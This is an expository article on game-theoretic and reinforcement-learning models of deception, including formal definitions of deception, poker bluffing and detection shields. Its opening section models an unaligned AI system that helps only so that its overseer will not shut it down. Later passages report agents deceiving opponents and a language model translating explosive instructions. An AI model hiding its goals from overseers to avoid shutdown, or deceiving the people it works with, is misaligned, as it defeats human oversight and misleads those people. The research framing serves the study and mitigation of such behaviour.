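# Computational models of deception and manipulation between agents in game-theoretic reinforcement learning

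## Games, beliefs and why a rational opponent is hard to fool

Game theory studies situations in which the result for each participant depends on what the others do. The participants often know different things, and one can sometimes gain by acting in a way that gives another a false belief. For example, a poker player may bet on a poor hand, or an army may put dummy tanks where it does not plan to attack. Researchers can study such behaviour using reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. They have artificial agents play a game many times and examine the policies the agents learn. A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each situation. The agent that misleads is called the deceiver, and the agent it misleads is called the target.

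*Deception in Game Theory* (Davis, 2016) traces the mathematical study of deception from John von Neumann's founding paper of 1928 through the Bayesian games of the 1960s, which use probabilities to represent hidden facts about a player. It also covers a 1970 "deception game" in which one player alters a list of numbers before the other picks from it. Economists later added targets of deception that reason imperfectly, and computer scientists added agents that learn.

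### A small game with a hidden type

*A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) describes a game between an AI system and a human overseer. Chance first determines the system's type, meaning its private characteristics. With probability 1/2 the system is aligned with what the human wants, and otherwise it is unaligned. Only the system knows its type. The system then chooses whether to help, and the human sees that choice before either shutting the system down or leaving it on. Each combination gives each player a payoff, a number the player tries to maximize (in reinforcement learning, the reward). Payoffs are listed with the system's first and the human's second.

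| System's type and action | Human leaves it on | Human shuts it down |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned, helps | 11, 1 | −9, −1 |
| Aligned, does not help | 9, 1 | −11, −1 |
| Unaligned, helps | 9, −1 | −11, 1 |
| Unaligned, does not help | 11, −1 | −9, 1 |

Suppose the system begins with an open policy and helps only if it is aligned. The human's best response, the policy that earns the most against this one, is to shut the system down if and only if it does not help, which earns the human 1 every time. The unaligned system then earns −9 but would earn 9 by helping, so the system's best response is to help whatever its type. Its behaviour then carries no information about its type, and both of the human's options earn 0 on average, so the human has no reason to change policy. Each policy is now a best response to the other, so the pair is an equilibrium.

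The disguise lowers the human's average payoff from 1 to 0, but it does not convince a human who understands the system's policy that the system is aligned. That human still assigns the initial probability of 1/2 to "unaligned". If the initial probability had been 0.6, shutting down a system that always helps would earn 0.2 on average and leaving it on would earn −0.2, so the human would shut it down and the disguise would fail.

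### What reinforcement learning adds

One can find that equilibrium by reasoning, but a reinforcement learner finds its policy by trial and error. It acts, observes the payoff, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high payoffs. Nobody has to program an unaligned system to disguise itself by helping. It would drift towards helping because it stayed on in the runs where it helped. Ward and colleagues cite a real case, the negotiation agents of Lewis and colleagues, which learned to deceive in self-play (play against copies of the learner) without explicit human design.

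A second agent also changes the learning problem, because the opponent is part of the learner's environment. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) explain in *AlphaExploitem*, a study of poker agents, that if the opponent's policy stays fixed, the game reduces to a one-player problem in which the probabilities of what happens next depend on the opponent. If the opponent is learning too, those probabilities shift while the learner is still estimating them, and each agent's actions become training data for the other. A deceiver can therefore try to influence what the target believes now or what it will learn to do later.

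### Beliefs that average out

In most games of interest, an agent observes only part of the situation, which is called partial observability. The overseer does not see the system's type, and a poker player does not see the other hand. Such an agent can hold a belief, which is a set of probabilities over the things it cannot observe, and revise it correctly with Bayes' rule. The agent multiplies the probability of each possibility before the observation (the prior) by how likely the observation would be if that possibility were true, then divides each result by the total so that they add up to one.

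Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, use the example of a die that is loaded with probability 0.1. A fair die shows a five one time in six and the loaded die one time in five. After a five, the probability of "loaded" becomes

(0.1 × 1/5) / (0.1 × 1/5 + 0.9 × 1/6) = 2/17,

or about 0.118. After any other number it falls to 8/83, about 0.096. A loaded die shows some other number in 80% of throws, so one throw will usually move the belief the wrong way.

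Someone who does not know which die is on the table should expect a five with probability 0.17, so the average of the two beliefs, weighted by how often each arises, is 0.17 × 2/17 + 0.83 × 8/83 = 0.1, which is the prior. This is true of any signal, because the chance of a signal times the belief after it is the chance that the signal and the hypothesis occur together, and those chances add up to the prior. If the die really is loaded, the average is slightly above the prior, at 0.10064. Francetich and Kreps prove that, whatever the truth is, the expected belief in it after a signal is never lower than before, because the signals that raise belief in the truth are the ones that the truth makes more frequent.

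The same reasoning applies when an opponent replaces the die. The opponent's policy sets the probability of each action for each type, which is all the information about the opponent that Bayes' rule requires. So if a target knows a deceiver's policy, the deceiver cannot shift the target's belief in a chosen direction on average. The more often the deceiver sends a misleading signal, the more heavily the target discounts it. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, calls beliefs "rational" only if they follow from Bayes' rule and the sender's actual policy. A target with such beliefs knows that some signals will mislead it, but it may still prefer to listen because occasionally misleading signals can be more useful than none.

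### The bluff in Kuhn poker

Harold Kuhn's 1950 poker game is small enough that all this can be checked by hand. *No-Regret Strategy Solving in Imperfect-Information Games via Pre-Trained Embedding* (2025), one of many recent papers that use the game as a standard model, gives these rules. Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card from a deck of three: Jack, Queen and King. The first player either checks, adding nothing, or bets one more chip. After a bet, the second player either calls by matching it or folds and gives up the pot. After a check, the second player may also check or may bet, and if they bet, the first player must call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

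Kuhn showed that the first player has a family of equilibrium policies, which bet a Jack with probability a, never bet a Queen, and bet a King with probability 3a, where a can be any number from 0 to 1/3. A Jack always loses when the players compare cards, so betting it is a bluff.

When a second player holding the Queen sees a bet, the first player must have the Jack or the King, which were equally likely before the bet. If the first player bets with probability a when holding the Jack and 3a when holding the King, Bayes' rule now gives the Jack a probability of a/(a + 3a) = 1/4. Calling wins two chips against the Jack and loses two against the King, for an average of 1/4 × 2 − 3/4 × 2 = −1. Folding also loses one chip, the one already in the pot, so the second player has no reason to prefer either.

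The one-to-three ratio produces this balance. If the first player bet Jacks as often as Kings, the belief after a bet would be 1/2, calling would average 0, and the opponent should always call with a Queen. If the first player bet Jacks a ninth as often as Kings, the belief would be 1/10, calling would average −1.6, and the opponent should always fold a Queen, which would give the first player reason to bluff more.

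When a = 1/3, the first player always bets with the King and bets one time in three with the Jack. An opponent holding the Queen then sees a bet in two thirds of hands and assigns a probability of 1/4 to the first player having the Jack. In the remaining third, it sees a check and can be certain of the Jack. Its average belief in the Jack is 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1 = 1/2, the same as the prior. Each bluff does mislead the opponent, because it lowers that belief from 1/2 to 1/4 when the first player has the Jack. But over all the hands in which the first player has the Jack, the belief averages 1/3 × 1/4 + 2/3 × 1 = 3/4.

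The first player also earns nothing extra by bluffing. Its expected payoff against the second player's equilibrium policy is −1/18 of a chip per hand for every permitted a, including a = 0, where it never bluffs. *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021) nonetheless finds "elements of deceptive behavior" in these equilibria. Whether that description is right depends on how deception is defined. If deception means inducing beliefs that Bayes' rule would not give, equilibrium excludes it. Sobel instead compares the belief a signal induces with the belief another available signal would have induced, and by that test the bluff is deceptive.

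### The limits a target can have

Bluffing becomes better than checking when the target is wrong about the bluffer's policy. Suppose the second player thinks the first player never bets a Jack, and so folds every Queen to a bet. Betting a Jack then loses half a chip on average, while checking it loses a full chip, so the first player can bluff with every Jack.

Experiments with trained agents have measured how much such mistakes are worth. Murgoci and colleagues trained a poker agent partly against hand-written, flawed opponents and gave it a record of the earlier hands against each one. In Kuhn poker, it won about 0.38 big blinds (the standard unit of wager) per hand from those opponents, while a baseline agent trained only against a league of its own past versions won about 0.03. The flawed opponents never adapted, which makes the agent look stronger than it would against opponents that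 do. Against flawed opponents it had not met in training, its raw winnings in Kuhn poker looked flat, although they rose as a share of the maximum possible. The agent exploited errors that its opponents already made, whereas a deceiver also causes the errors. Both exploitation and deception need an opponent that can be wrong in a regular way.

Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational?*, makes a similar point using cheap talk, meaning messages that don't directly affect payoffs or commit anyone to anything. Between enemies, a message that helped the listener would hurt the speaker, so in equilibrium the speaker says nothing informative and the listener ignores the messages. Yet in 1944 the Allies set up a fake invasion army in the Thames Estuary, the Germans over-defended Calais, and the Allies landed in Normandy. One success proves little, because a rational opponent can also be wrong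 once. But equilibrium rules out deception that keeps misleading an opponent in the same direction, because it assumes that each player is right about the other's policy. Ettinger and Jehiel (2005), in *Towards a Theory of Deception*, therefore state that nobody can deceive an agent that perfectly understands its opponent's strategy.

A model of systematic deception must therefore limit the target in some way. The target may predict from a crude record of past play, follow a learning rule that another agent can steer, hold a wrong model of the speaker, or reason only a step or two about what others think.

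Ettinger and Jehiel model a target that keeps only a crude record of how others behave. It has learned that people who make eye contact are mostly not manipulative, and it applies this average in every encounter. Suppose half of all people are manipulative and make eye contact only in the quarter of encounters where they want something, while everyone else always makes eye contact. The target's statistics then give a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5) = 0.8 that a person who makes eye contact is harmless. That figure is correct across all encounters. But in the encounters where manipulative people want something, everyone makes eye contact, so the right probability is 0.5. The target still believes 0.8 every time, so its beliefs in those encounters do not average to the true probability.

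A learning rule can be steerable without involving beliefs. For example, a Kuhn poker player might call a little more often with a Queen each time such a call wins. An opponent could encourage this habit by betting with Jacks for a while, losing one chip more on each called bluff than it would by checking. It could then bet only with Kings, gaining one chip more each time a Queen calls than when it folds. The opponent comes out ahead if the player keeps calling with Queens long enough for these gains to exceed the earlier losses. Choosing a policy for its effect on another agent's learning is called opponent shaping.

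The simplest mistake a receiver can make about a sender is to believe whatever it says. Sobel defines a credulous receiver as one that takes each message at its accepted meaning, so after a lie it assigns zero probability to the truth. He also describes a subtler error from Madarász, in which a receiver can pay to check a report and wrongly believes that the sender may know how much checking costs. When checking is fairly cheap, this receiver checks too rarely because it assumes that the low cost has already deterred the sender from lying.

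Crawford describes an experiment by Brocas and colleagues that clearly shows shallow reasoning. Two players may bet on three equally likely states. Player 1 learns only whether the state is C, and player 2 only whether it is A. If both bet, player 1 gets 25, 5 or 20 in states A, B and C, and player 2 gets 0, 30 or 5. If either passes, both get 10. Player 2 should pass in A. When player 1 knows that the state is A or B, it should therefore expect player 2 to bet only in B, where player 1 gets 5, and should pass too. By the same logic, player 2 should pass in B and C, so no bet ever takes place. About half of the subjects bet anyway. A player who assumes that the opponent chooses at random expects an average of 15 from betting in A or B, and so bets. Researchers call this level-1 reasoning. A level-2 player best responds to level-1 players, and each higher level best responds to the one below.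 Brocas and colleagues found groups of subjects matching levels 1, 2 and 3.

The target's depth of reasoning matters to the deceiver because the same signal can fool one target and save another. Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, modelled populations that mix rational and boundedly rational players, and in some leading cases the rational players exploit the others without being fooled themselves. His later lecture uses an example from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, in which the general Kongming waits in ambush on the Huarong Road and lights campfires there. His fleeing enemy Cao Cao, sure that the fires are a bluff, takes that road into the ambush. A general who took the smoke as a sign of troops would have gone the other way and escaped.

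## Choosing a formal definition

Defining deception as making false statements excludes cases where an accurate signal misleads someone. Kongming's campfires, for example, misled Cao Cao even though they burned where Kongming's troops really were. The definition also can't be used to classify a bet in Kuhn poker, because a bet is not a statement. A researcher who wants a program to reward, penalize or count deception has to decide in advance whether such cases count. Four recent definitions use formulas to decide this, and they disagree even about a very small game.

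### The war game

*Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) illustrates its definition with a game between a defender, which may deceive, and a target. The defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the defender knows which. The defender then defends or retreats, and the target sees this before choosing whether to attack. The target earns 1 if it attacks a weak defender or does not attack a strong one, and 0 otherwise. The defender earns 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak, plus 2 if the target does not attack. The table lists the defender's payoff first.

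| Defender's type and action | Target holds back | Target attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, defends | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Strong, retreats | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Weak, defends | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Weak, retreats | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In one equilibrium, the defender always defends and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. As with the AI system that always helps, the defender's action carries no information, so a target that knows the policy still gives "strong" a probability of 0.9. It earns more by holding back (0.9) than by attacking (0.1). The defender earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 on average. Under an honest policy, weak defenders would retreat, the target would attack them, and the average would be 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8.

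This target understands the defender's policy correctly, and its belief is right on average. But one defender in ten is weak and escapes an attack the target would have made if it had known this. The definitions differ on whether that defender has deceived the target.

### An intended false belief

Ward and colleagues start from a philosophical account by Thomas Carson, in which to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that the deceiver does not share. They put it into a structural causal game, a graph whose arrows show how chance events, decisions and payoffs depend on each other and what each agent sees when it decides. With such a graph, one can change a single thing, such as letting the target see the defender's type, and work out how the agents would then act. A deceiver S deceives a target T about a proposition φ if

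1. S intends to bring about T's decision,
2. T believes φ, and φ is false, and
3. S does not believe φ.

Both "believes" and "intends" are defined by behaviour. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it knew φ to be true and would have acted differently had it known φ to be false. Let φ be "the defender is strong". The target holds back, as it would if it knew the defender was strong, but it would attack if it knew the defender was weak. It therefore believes φ, and this belief is false when the defender is weak. The test counts a probability of 0.9 simply as belief, and would do the same with 0.51. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a continuous measure might be more precise.

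The test for intention looks for the agent's reason. If the effect had been guaranteed anyway, would the agent have chosen something else? Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give the full formula. Call each way the chance events can turn out a setting. An agent with policy π intentionally causes the outcomes Y in the settings W if there is an alternative policy π′ for which

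expected payoff of π ≤ expected payoff of π′, with Y fixed in the settings W at the values it takes under π,

and no smaller choice of Y or W would do. The last clause removes side effects. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the fire. If the money were certain to arrive anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intends to get the money. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still light the fire, so he does not intend to destroy it.

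In the war game, π is "always defend", which earns 2.9, and π′ is the honest policy. If the target were certain not to attack weak defenders, the honest policy would earn 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 3 = 3.0. This is more than 2.9, so the defender hides its weakness in order to prevent the attack. Guaranteeing that the target does not attack strong defenders would change nothing, because it does not attack them under the honest policy either. The smallest W therefore contains only the setting in which the defender is weak, which is exactly where the target's belief is false.

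The third condition also holds. The defender would defend whether or not φ were true, so it does not count as believing φ. By the same test, it does not believe that it is weak either, even though it has seen its own type. Under the definition, a weak defender still deceives.

The conditions also exclude false beliefs that the sender did not intend to cause. In one example, a submarine honestly signals the location of a minefield, but noise garbles the message and a second submarine forms a false belief. The sender wanted to influence the other's course, but not in that direction. The 2023 definition excludes this case because, under its rule, an agent intends only the best outcome it could bring about. Ward and colleagues criticize that rule, which comes from earlier work by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, in their 2024 paper. Their counterexample is a recommender system that shows addictive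 videos to keep a user watching. The best result for the system is that the user falls asleep with the app running, so under the old rule the system would intend only that result, which it cannot influence. The newer formula avoids this problem and still counts the submarine's effect as unintended, since guaranteeing the wrong turn would not make any other message as good for the sender.

In the second example, a tennis umpire who sees the ball correctly 99% of the time sincerely calls a ball "in" when it was out. The umpire intends the player to accept the call, and the player forms a false belief as a result. But the umpire also believes the call, so the third condition fails and the umpire has not deceived the player.

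### A message that leaves the target worse off

Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, leave out intention and look at what happens to the target. In their main example, Sam is selling a house and tells Luca about some of its features. Luca revises his belief using his own model of how Sam talks, which may be wrong, and then decides whether to arrange a viewing. Sam is deceptive if Luca does worse than he would have done by acting on his prior:

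regret = (target's expected payoff if it acts on its prior) − (target's expected payoff if it acts on its belief after the messages),

with both payoffs summed over all time steps. The speaker is deceptive if the regret is positive, altruistic if it is negative and neutral if it is zero. The formula printed in the paper subtracts the other way round, which would make a harmful message negative. The order here follows the paper's verbal explanation.

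Suppose that viewing the house is worth 1 to Luca if it suits him and −1 if it does not, and that he thinks there is a 40% chance it will. With that prior, he would stay at home and get 0. Sam truthfully mentions the three bathrooms but omits that there is only one bedroom. Luca raises his estimate to 70% and views the house, which does not suit him. His regret is 0 − (−1) = 1, so Sam's true statement was deceptive. It can also be deceptive under Ward's definition, which requires a false belief but not a false statement. Conversely, if Luca wrongly suspects that the roof leaks, and Sam's false claim that it is new gets him to view a house that suits him, the regret is −1 and Sam counts as altruistic.

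In the war game, the regret is zero because the target holds back with the signal and would also have held back without it, given its prior of 0.9. When the defender is weak, the target earns 0 either way.

Abdulhai and colleagues also allow the "payoff" in the formula to stand for the accuracy of the target's beliefs. A white lie can then count as deceptive about the facts even though it benefits the target. For a target that knows the defender's policy, the accuracy version again gives zero regret, because the target's belief does not change. A naive target, which thinks that only strong defenders defend, becomes certain that the defender is strong. If the defender is weak, the probability the target assigns to the truth falls from 0.1 to 0, so the regret is 0.1.

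The choice of accuracy score can change the result. When the defender is strong, the naive target's probability for the truth rises from 0.9 to 1. Averaged over both types, its regret is 0.1 × 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.1 = −0.08, which makes the target look better informed than before. But its average squared error (the squared gap between its belief in "strong" and the truth, counted as 1 or 0) rises from 0.09 to 0.10. Reporting such a measure separately for each type is safer than relying on one average.

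When the payoff is the target's earnings, a rational target that knows the speaker's policy cannot lose on average by listening, because it can always ignore the message. Regret averaged over all states can therefore be positive only if the target is wrong about the speaker, which is why it matters that Luca's model of Sam need not be correct.

The formula makes no exception for honest errors, so the umpire would count as deceptive if judged only by the one bad call, which harmed the player. But a player who listens does far better, on average across all the umpire's calls, than one who guesses.

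### A false type and a disappointed target

*Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) studies a deceiver that reasons one level deeper than its target, so it can simulate how the target will interpret each action. The paper defines a policy as deceptive if the deceiver knowingly uses it to give the target a false belief about the deceiver's type, and expresses this definition in three conditions.

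The policy must pay. Its expected total payoff to the deceiver has to be at least as high as that of any other policy:

V(deceptive policy) ≥ V(any other policy).

It must also mislead. In every round of some stretch of the game, there has to be a false type that the target considers at least as likely as the true one, given the history so far:

P(false type | history) ≥ P(true type | history).

And the target must end up with less than it expected. Its expectation is an average over the types it considers possible, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is, and the following difference has to be negative:

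payoff received − Σ P(type) × payoff expected from that type.

The weak defender meets all three conditions. Always defending earns 2.9, more than any other policy can earn against this target. The target assigns probability 0.9 to "strong" and 0.1 to "weak". It expects 0.9 from holding back but receives 0, a shortfall of 0.9.

But the target thought "strong" more likely before the defender did anything, and the second condition does not check whether the deceiver's actions caused the false belief. In a game with two equally likely types, a deceiver that did nothing would satisfy it. A single shortfall may also be bad luck. When the defender is strong, the target expects 0.9 and receives 1, so its surprises over both types average 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. In the bargaining game that Alon and colleagues simulate, however, the target cannot model an opponent that plans around the target's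 beliefs, and the shortfall persists from round to round.

They would ideally compare the target's payoff with what a target that reasons deeply enough to see through the bluff would have earned. The target can never learn that amount, so they use its own expectation instead. The two measures give different results in the war game. Strong and weak defenders behave identically, so even a very deep reasoner would hold back and earn 0 from a weak one, which means the target has lost nothing compared with that reasoner.

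The word "knowingly" also matters, because none of the inequalities expresses it. If the hidden fact were the location of the minefield rather than the sender's type, the honest submarine could satisfy them all. Its best policy is to signal honestly, the garbled message makes a false location look more likely, and the other vessel does worse than it expected.

### Profit beyond what an open policy could earn

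Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, have in mind the pool shark, who loses a few games on purpose to draw an opponent into playing for money. Their target plays the same game many times and predicts the deceiver's next action from how often it has chosen each action before. They define non-deceptive play as following a fixed and publicly known policy, which may be randomized. The most a player can earn in this way, when the opponent best responds to the announced policy, is called the Stackelberg value. Deception is worth whatever a player can earn beyond that over T rounds:

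deception bonus = (highest total payoff from any sequence of T actions) − T × (Stackelberg value per round).

Under this definition, the equilibrium bluff in Kuhn poker is not deceptive, because a player could announce how often it bets a Jack without losing anything. Ahmadi and colleagues regard randomizing as a way to be unpredictable, and reserve the term "deception" for encouraging an expectation and then breaking it.

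Their games have no hidden types, so the definition applies to the war game only by analogy, with the defender announcing a whole policy such as "I defend whatever my type". Always defending earns 2.9, and no other announcement earns more. For instance, the defender could announce that it will retreat every time when weak and one time in nine when strong. A retreat would then be equally likely to come from either type, so the target would have no reason to attack after one. Each weak defender would gain 1 and each retreating strong defender would lose 1, but since 0.1 × 1 = 0.9 × 1/9 × 1, the average would still be 2.9. The bonus is zero, and the weak defender has not deceived anyone.

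A target that best responds to the deceiver's actual policy can never give the deceiver more than the Stackelberg value, so a positive bonus means the target is limited in some way. The size of the bonus varies greatly between games. Because the formula contains only the deceiver's payoffs, it cannot be used to determine what the target believed or, in general, whether the target lost anything. In a zero-sum game, the target's loss follows from the deceiver's gain.

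### When the definitions agree

The disagreement about the war game depends on the target being right about the defender's policy. Suppose instead that only 40% of defenders are strong, and that the target wrongly expects every weak defender to retreat. The target would attack without a signal, but it does not attack anyone who defends. A defender that always defends earns 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.4, compared with 1.8 for an honest one.

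When this defender is weak, Ward's conditions hold as before. The target would have earned 1 by acting on its prior and earns 0, so its regret is 1. Alon's conditions also hold, with a shortfall of 1, because the target was certain it was right to hold back. The bonus is measured against the best policy the defender could have announced, which is to defend whenever it is strong and two times in three when it is weak. A defence then comes equally often from both types, so the target has no reason to attack, and the defender earns 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × (2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1) = 2.2. The bonus is 2.4 − 2.2 = 0.2 per round while the target keeps its mistaken trust.

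| Definition | 90% strong, target knows the policy | 40% strong, target trusts every defence |
|---|---|---|
| Ward and colleagues: intended false belief | Deceptive when weak | Deceptive when weak |
| Abdulhai and colleagues: regret in earnings | Neutral, 0 | Deceptive when weak, 1 |
| Alon and colleagues: false type and shortfall | Deceptive when weak, 0.9 | Deceptive when weak, 1 |
| Ahmadi and colleagues: deception bonus | None, 0 | 0.2 per round |

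A modeller who builds a specific mistake into the target agent can expect definitions of deception to agree more often. In a study of equilibrium play between rational agents, whether any behaviour counts as deception can depend on the definition chosen.

### Manipulation without a false belief

Deception is one kind of manipulation, but it is also possible to manipulate someone without deceiving them. For example, someone who wants a friend to drive instead of fly could describe a recent plane crash accurately and in detail, hoping to frighten the friend, who may still know the true odds of a crash. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), by Carroll and colleagues, sorts the possible notions of manipulation along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

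*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a proposal for defining terms in the European Union's AI law, explains the first two. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour raises its reward in training. It has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves some objective, even if it does not think as a human does. The proposal includes intent in order to distinguish systematic manipulation from something that happens by chance.

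These axes help explain why the formal definitions disagree. Ward's 2023 definition depends on intent. Abdulhai's depends on harm to the target's payoff or the accuracy of its beliefs. Alon's combines an incentive for the deceiver with a loss for the target. Ahmadi's benchmark is close to covertness, since it measures what a player could earn if its policy were known.

An earlier definition by Ward and colleagues, in the paper that introduced the shutdown game, relies on incentive alone. A system has an incentive to deceive a target about a fact if, in equilibrium, letting the target see the fact would both remove the system's influence on the target's decision and change that decision. The definition mentions neither beliefs nor intentions, so it covers more cases. Their examples include a system that misleads a human as a side effect of pursuing accurate predictions and one that denies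 a human access to information the system itself does not have.

Researchers disagree about whether manipulation must be covert. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of an interface that warns users about manipulative chatbots, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* reviews the objection that requiring covertness is too strict, because many clear cases of manipulation are not covert. For example, a person can manipulate a partner by openly sulking until the partner gives in. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* takes a middle position and treats covertness as a good proxy that sometimes backfires. In a game, one also has to specify what is covert, because a player can hide some things and not others. The defender in the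 war game, for instance, can publish its policy and still conceal its type.

Manipulation can also be classified by which part of the target it acts on. Alon and colleagues call it indirect when a deceiver acts on the target's perception. For example, a buyer may feign interest in an unwanted item so that the seller misjudges the buyer's tastes and lowers the price of the wanted one. The seller reasons as before, but from different evidence. In direct manipulation, which includes opponent shaping, the manipulator interferes with how the target makes or learns its decisions.

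Many learning agents have no explicit beliefs, which affects the choice of definition. The Kuhn poker player that calls a little more often after each winning call never assigns a probability to its opponent's type, so it has no beliefs to compare under Alon's second condition. Ward's behavioural test can still apply, provided we can say how the player would act if it knew that its opponent had stopped bluffing. The deception bonus requires only the payoffs and the learning rule, but it would count any profitable steering of a learner as deception, even without a false expectation.

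### Objections about intent

Ward and colleagues acknowledge that beliefs and intentions may not be identifiable from behaviour. Two agents may act alike for different reasons, and those reasons are hard to find by inspecting a trained network. A definition that depends on intent may therefore be impossible to apply.

Ward and colleagues (2024) prove that an observer can identify an agent's intentions without knowing its goal. They assume that the agent chooses an optimal policy after every possible change to its environment, and prefers one policy to another only when it earns strictly more. The observer fixes an outcome in advance and sees whether the agent changes its policy. This test finds exactly the intentions that the payoff formula gives. In the war game, the observer would make the target always hold back and let the defender learn again. If weak defenders began to retreat, the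 observer could conclude that they had been defending to prevent an attack.

They apply this test to CoinRun, a video game in which an agent must collect a coin. One agent was trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end of the level, so collecting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its policy. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin.

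Real systems satisfy the theorem's assumptions only roughly, and the test can miss an intention or find one that is not there. It can miss one when a trained agent keeps an old policy out of habit, even though a new one would be equally good. An experiment with GPT-4 shows the opposite error. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive when Ward and colleagues asked it to, but refused when the request added that the user already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text so that the user would learn to make the explosive. More likely, the extra sentence made the request look more dangerous. An intervention should fix the outcome without giving the agent other reasons to change its behaviour, which is easier in a small game than in a conversation.

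Language models offer a second kind of evidence, because they can write down their plans. *When Agents Lie* (2026) studied three frontier models in six standard repeated games and recorded each model's private plan, public announcement and final action. When an agent acted against its announcement, it had usually stated the deviation in its private plan. It had done so more than 90% of the time in the conditions with the most deception, although the rate for a single model ranged from 0% to 98.6% depending on the game. A plan written before the announcement is better evidence of premeditation than the deviation alone, but it does not prove that the plan caused the action. This evidence is also unavailable for most agents trained by reinforcement learning in small games, because they write no plans.

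A definition can also omit intent. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) notes that deception can be a deliberate strategy, a defensive mechanism or a by-product of learning. Someone who wants to protect the target may care about all three equally, but someone who wants to assign responsibility will probably want to distinguish the submarine's accident from the defender's disguise.

### Objections about harm and the baseline

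A lie does not have to hurt anyone. If Sam falsely tells Luca that the kitchen is new, and Luca would have viewed the house anyway, most people would say that Sam lied, yet Luca's regret in earnings is zero. The accuracy version does register the lie, because it made Luca's beliefs less accurate. Abdulhai and colleagues recommend combining the two versions, which matched people's ratings of deceptiveness better than either one alone. The combination requires choosing or estimating weights for beliefs and earnings.

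Any measure of harm also needs an alternative to compare with. In the original war game, the target earns 0 when the defender is weak and 0.9 on average. Its loss depends on the alternative:

| Compared with | Loss when the defender is weak | Average loss over both types |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on its prior | 0 | 0 |
| Facing an honest defender | 1 | 0.1 |
| Seeing the defender's type | 1 | 0.1 |
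| Its own expectation | 0.9 | 0 |

Abdulhai and colleagues use the prior as their baseline, which is a lenient standard for speakers. A seller who hides nine defects and reveals one counts as altruistic if the revelation helps the buyer. Comparing with the full truth would be stricter, but a speaker with limited time could rarely meet that standard. Abdulhai and colleagues point out that omissions can be unavoidable because nobody can describe everything. A comparison with the most helpful message the speaker could have sent would fall between the two in strictness, but it would require computing that message.

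Ward's definition does not measure harm, but its test for intention still requires choosing which alternative policies to compare with the deceiver's. The honest policy is an obvious choice in the war game, but in a large game it may be unclear what an honest agent would have done.

### Matching the definition to the purpose

Ward's definition suits a designer who wants to stop an agent from learning deceptive policies without punishing accidents. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) turns the definition into a program that goes through every setting of a game and checks the conditions against an honest reference policy. The paper uses this program as a shield, which lets the agent adopt a better policy during training only if the check finds no deception. In the war game, the shielded agent learned the best honest policy, while an unshielded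 agent learned to disguise weakness.

Sahbane and colleagues compared the shield with a simpler defence that removes the deceiver's influence on the target's decision during training. This defence also worked in the war game, but it failed in a second game, in which the deceiver knows a number and can earn reward only by influencing the target's bet on it. In one round in ten, the deceiver would gain more from a wrong bet than from a right one. Without that influence, the agent had no reward to learn from, whereas the shielded agent learned to report the number honestly. Both games last a single step, and the target's policy never changes. The researchers warn that checking every setting may become infeasible in larger games, and that the shield needs a safe policy to start from.

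Abdulhai's regret is more convenient for training an agent that communicates because it is a number that a designer can subtract from the agent's reward. But the designer needs a model of the listener, and a penalty based only on the listener's reward would leave harmless lies unpunished.

During play, a target can compare what it receives with what it expected, but it cannot inspect the deceiver's intentions or compute what a wiser agent would have earned. Alon's shortfall is therefore the most useful quantity for a target that wants to protect itself, provided it waits enough rounds to rule out bad luck.

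The deception bonus suits a researcher who wants to know how much an opponent could exploit a particular learning rule. It requires no judgement about beliefs or motives, but the researcher has to compute the deceiver's best sequence of actions, which can be hard.

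## Deceiving an opponent that infers intentions

If an opponent infers an agent's goals from its actions, the agent can mislead it by choosing those actions with the inference in mind. For example, a house buyer might hide her enthusiasm to keep the price down. She has to predict what the seller will conclude from her behaviour, so a model of her deception must include her beliefs about the seller's beliefs.

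### Beliefs about another agent's beliefs

Researchers often model a single agent that cannot observe the full state of the world as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. At each step the agent acts, receives an observation that depends on the hidden state, and updates its belief about that state. It chooses the action with the highest expected total payoff, including the value of anything it might learn. A POMDP does not model a second agent separately, so that agent's actions appear only as noise in the environment.

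Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, add that place. In their interactive POMDP, the agent holds a belief about two things together:

interactive state = (state of the world, model of the other agent).

One agent's model of another can be as simple as a fixed probability for each action. It can also be a full type, which consists of the other agent's belief, its payoffs, its available actions and what it can observe. The first agent then assumes that the other acts rationally given its belief, which may itself be about the first agent.

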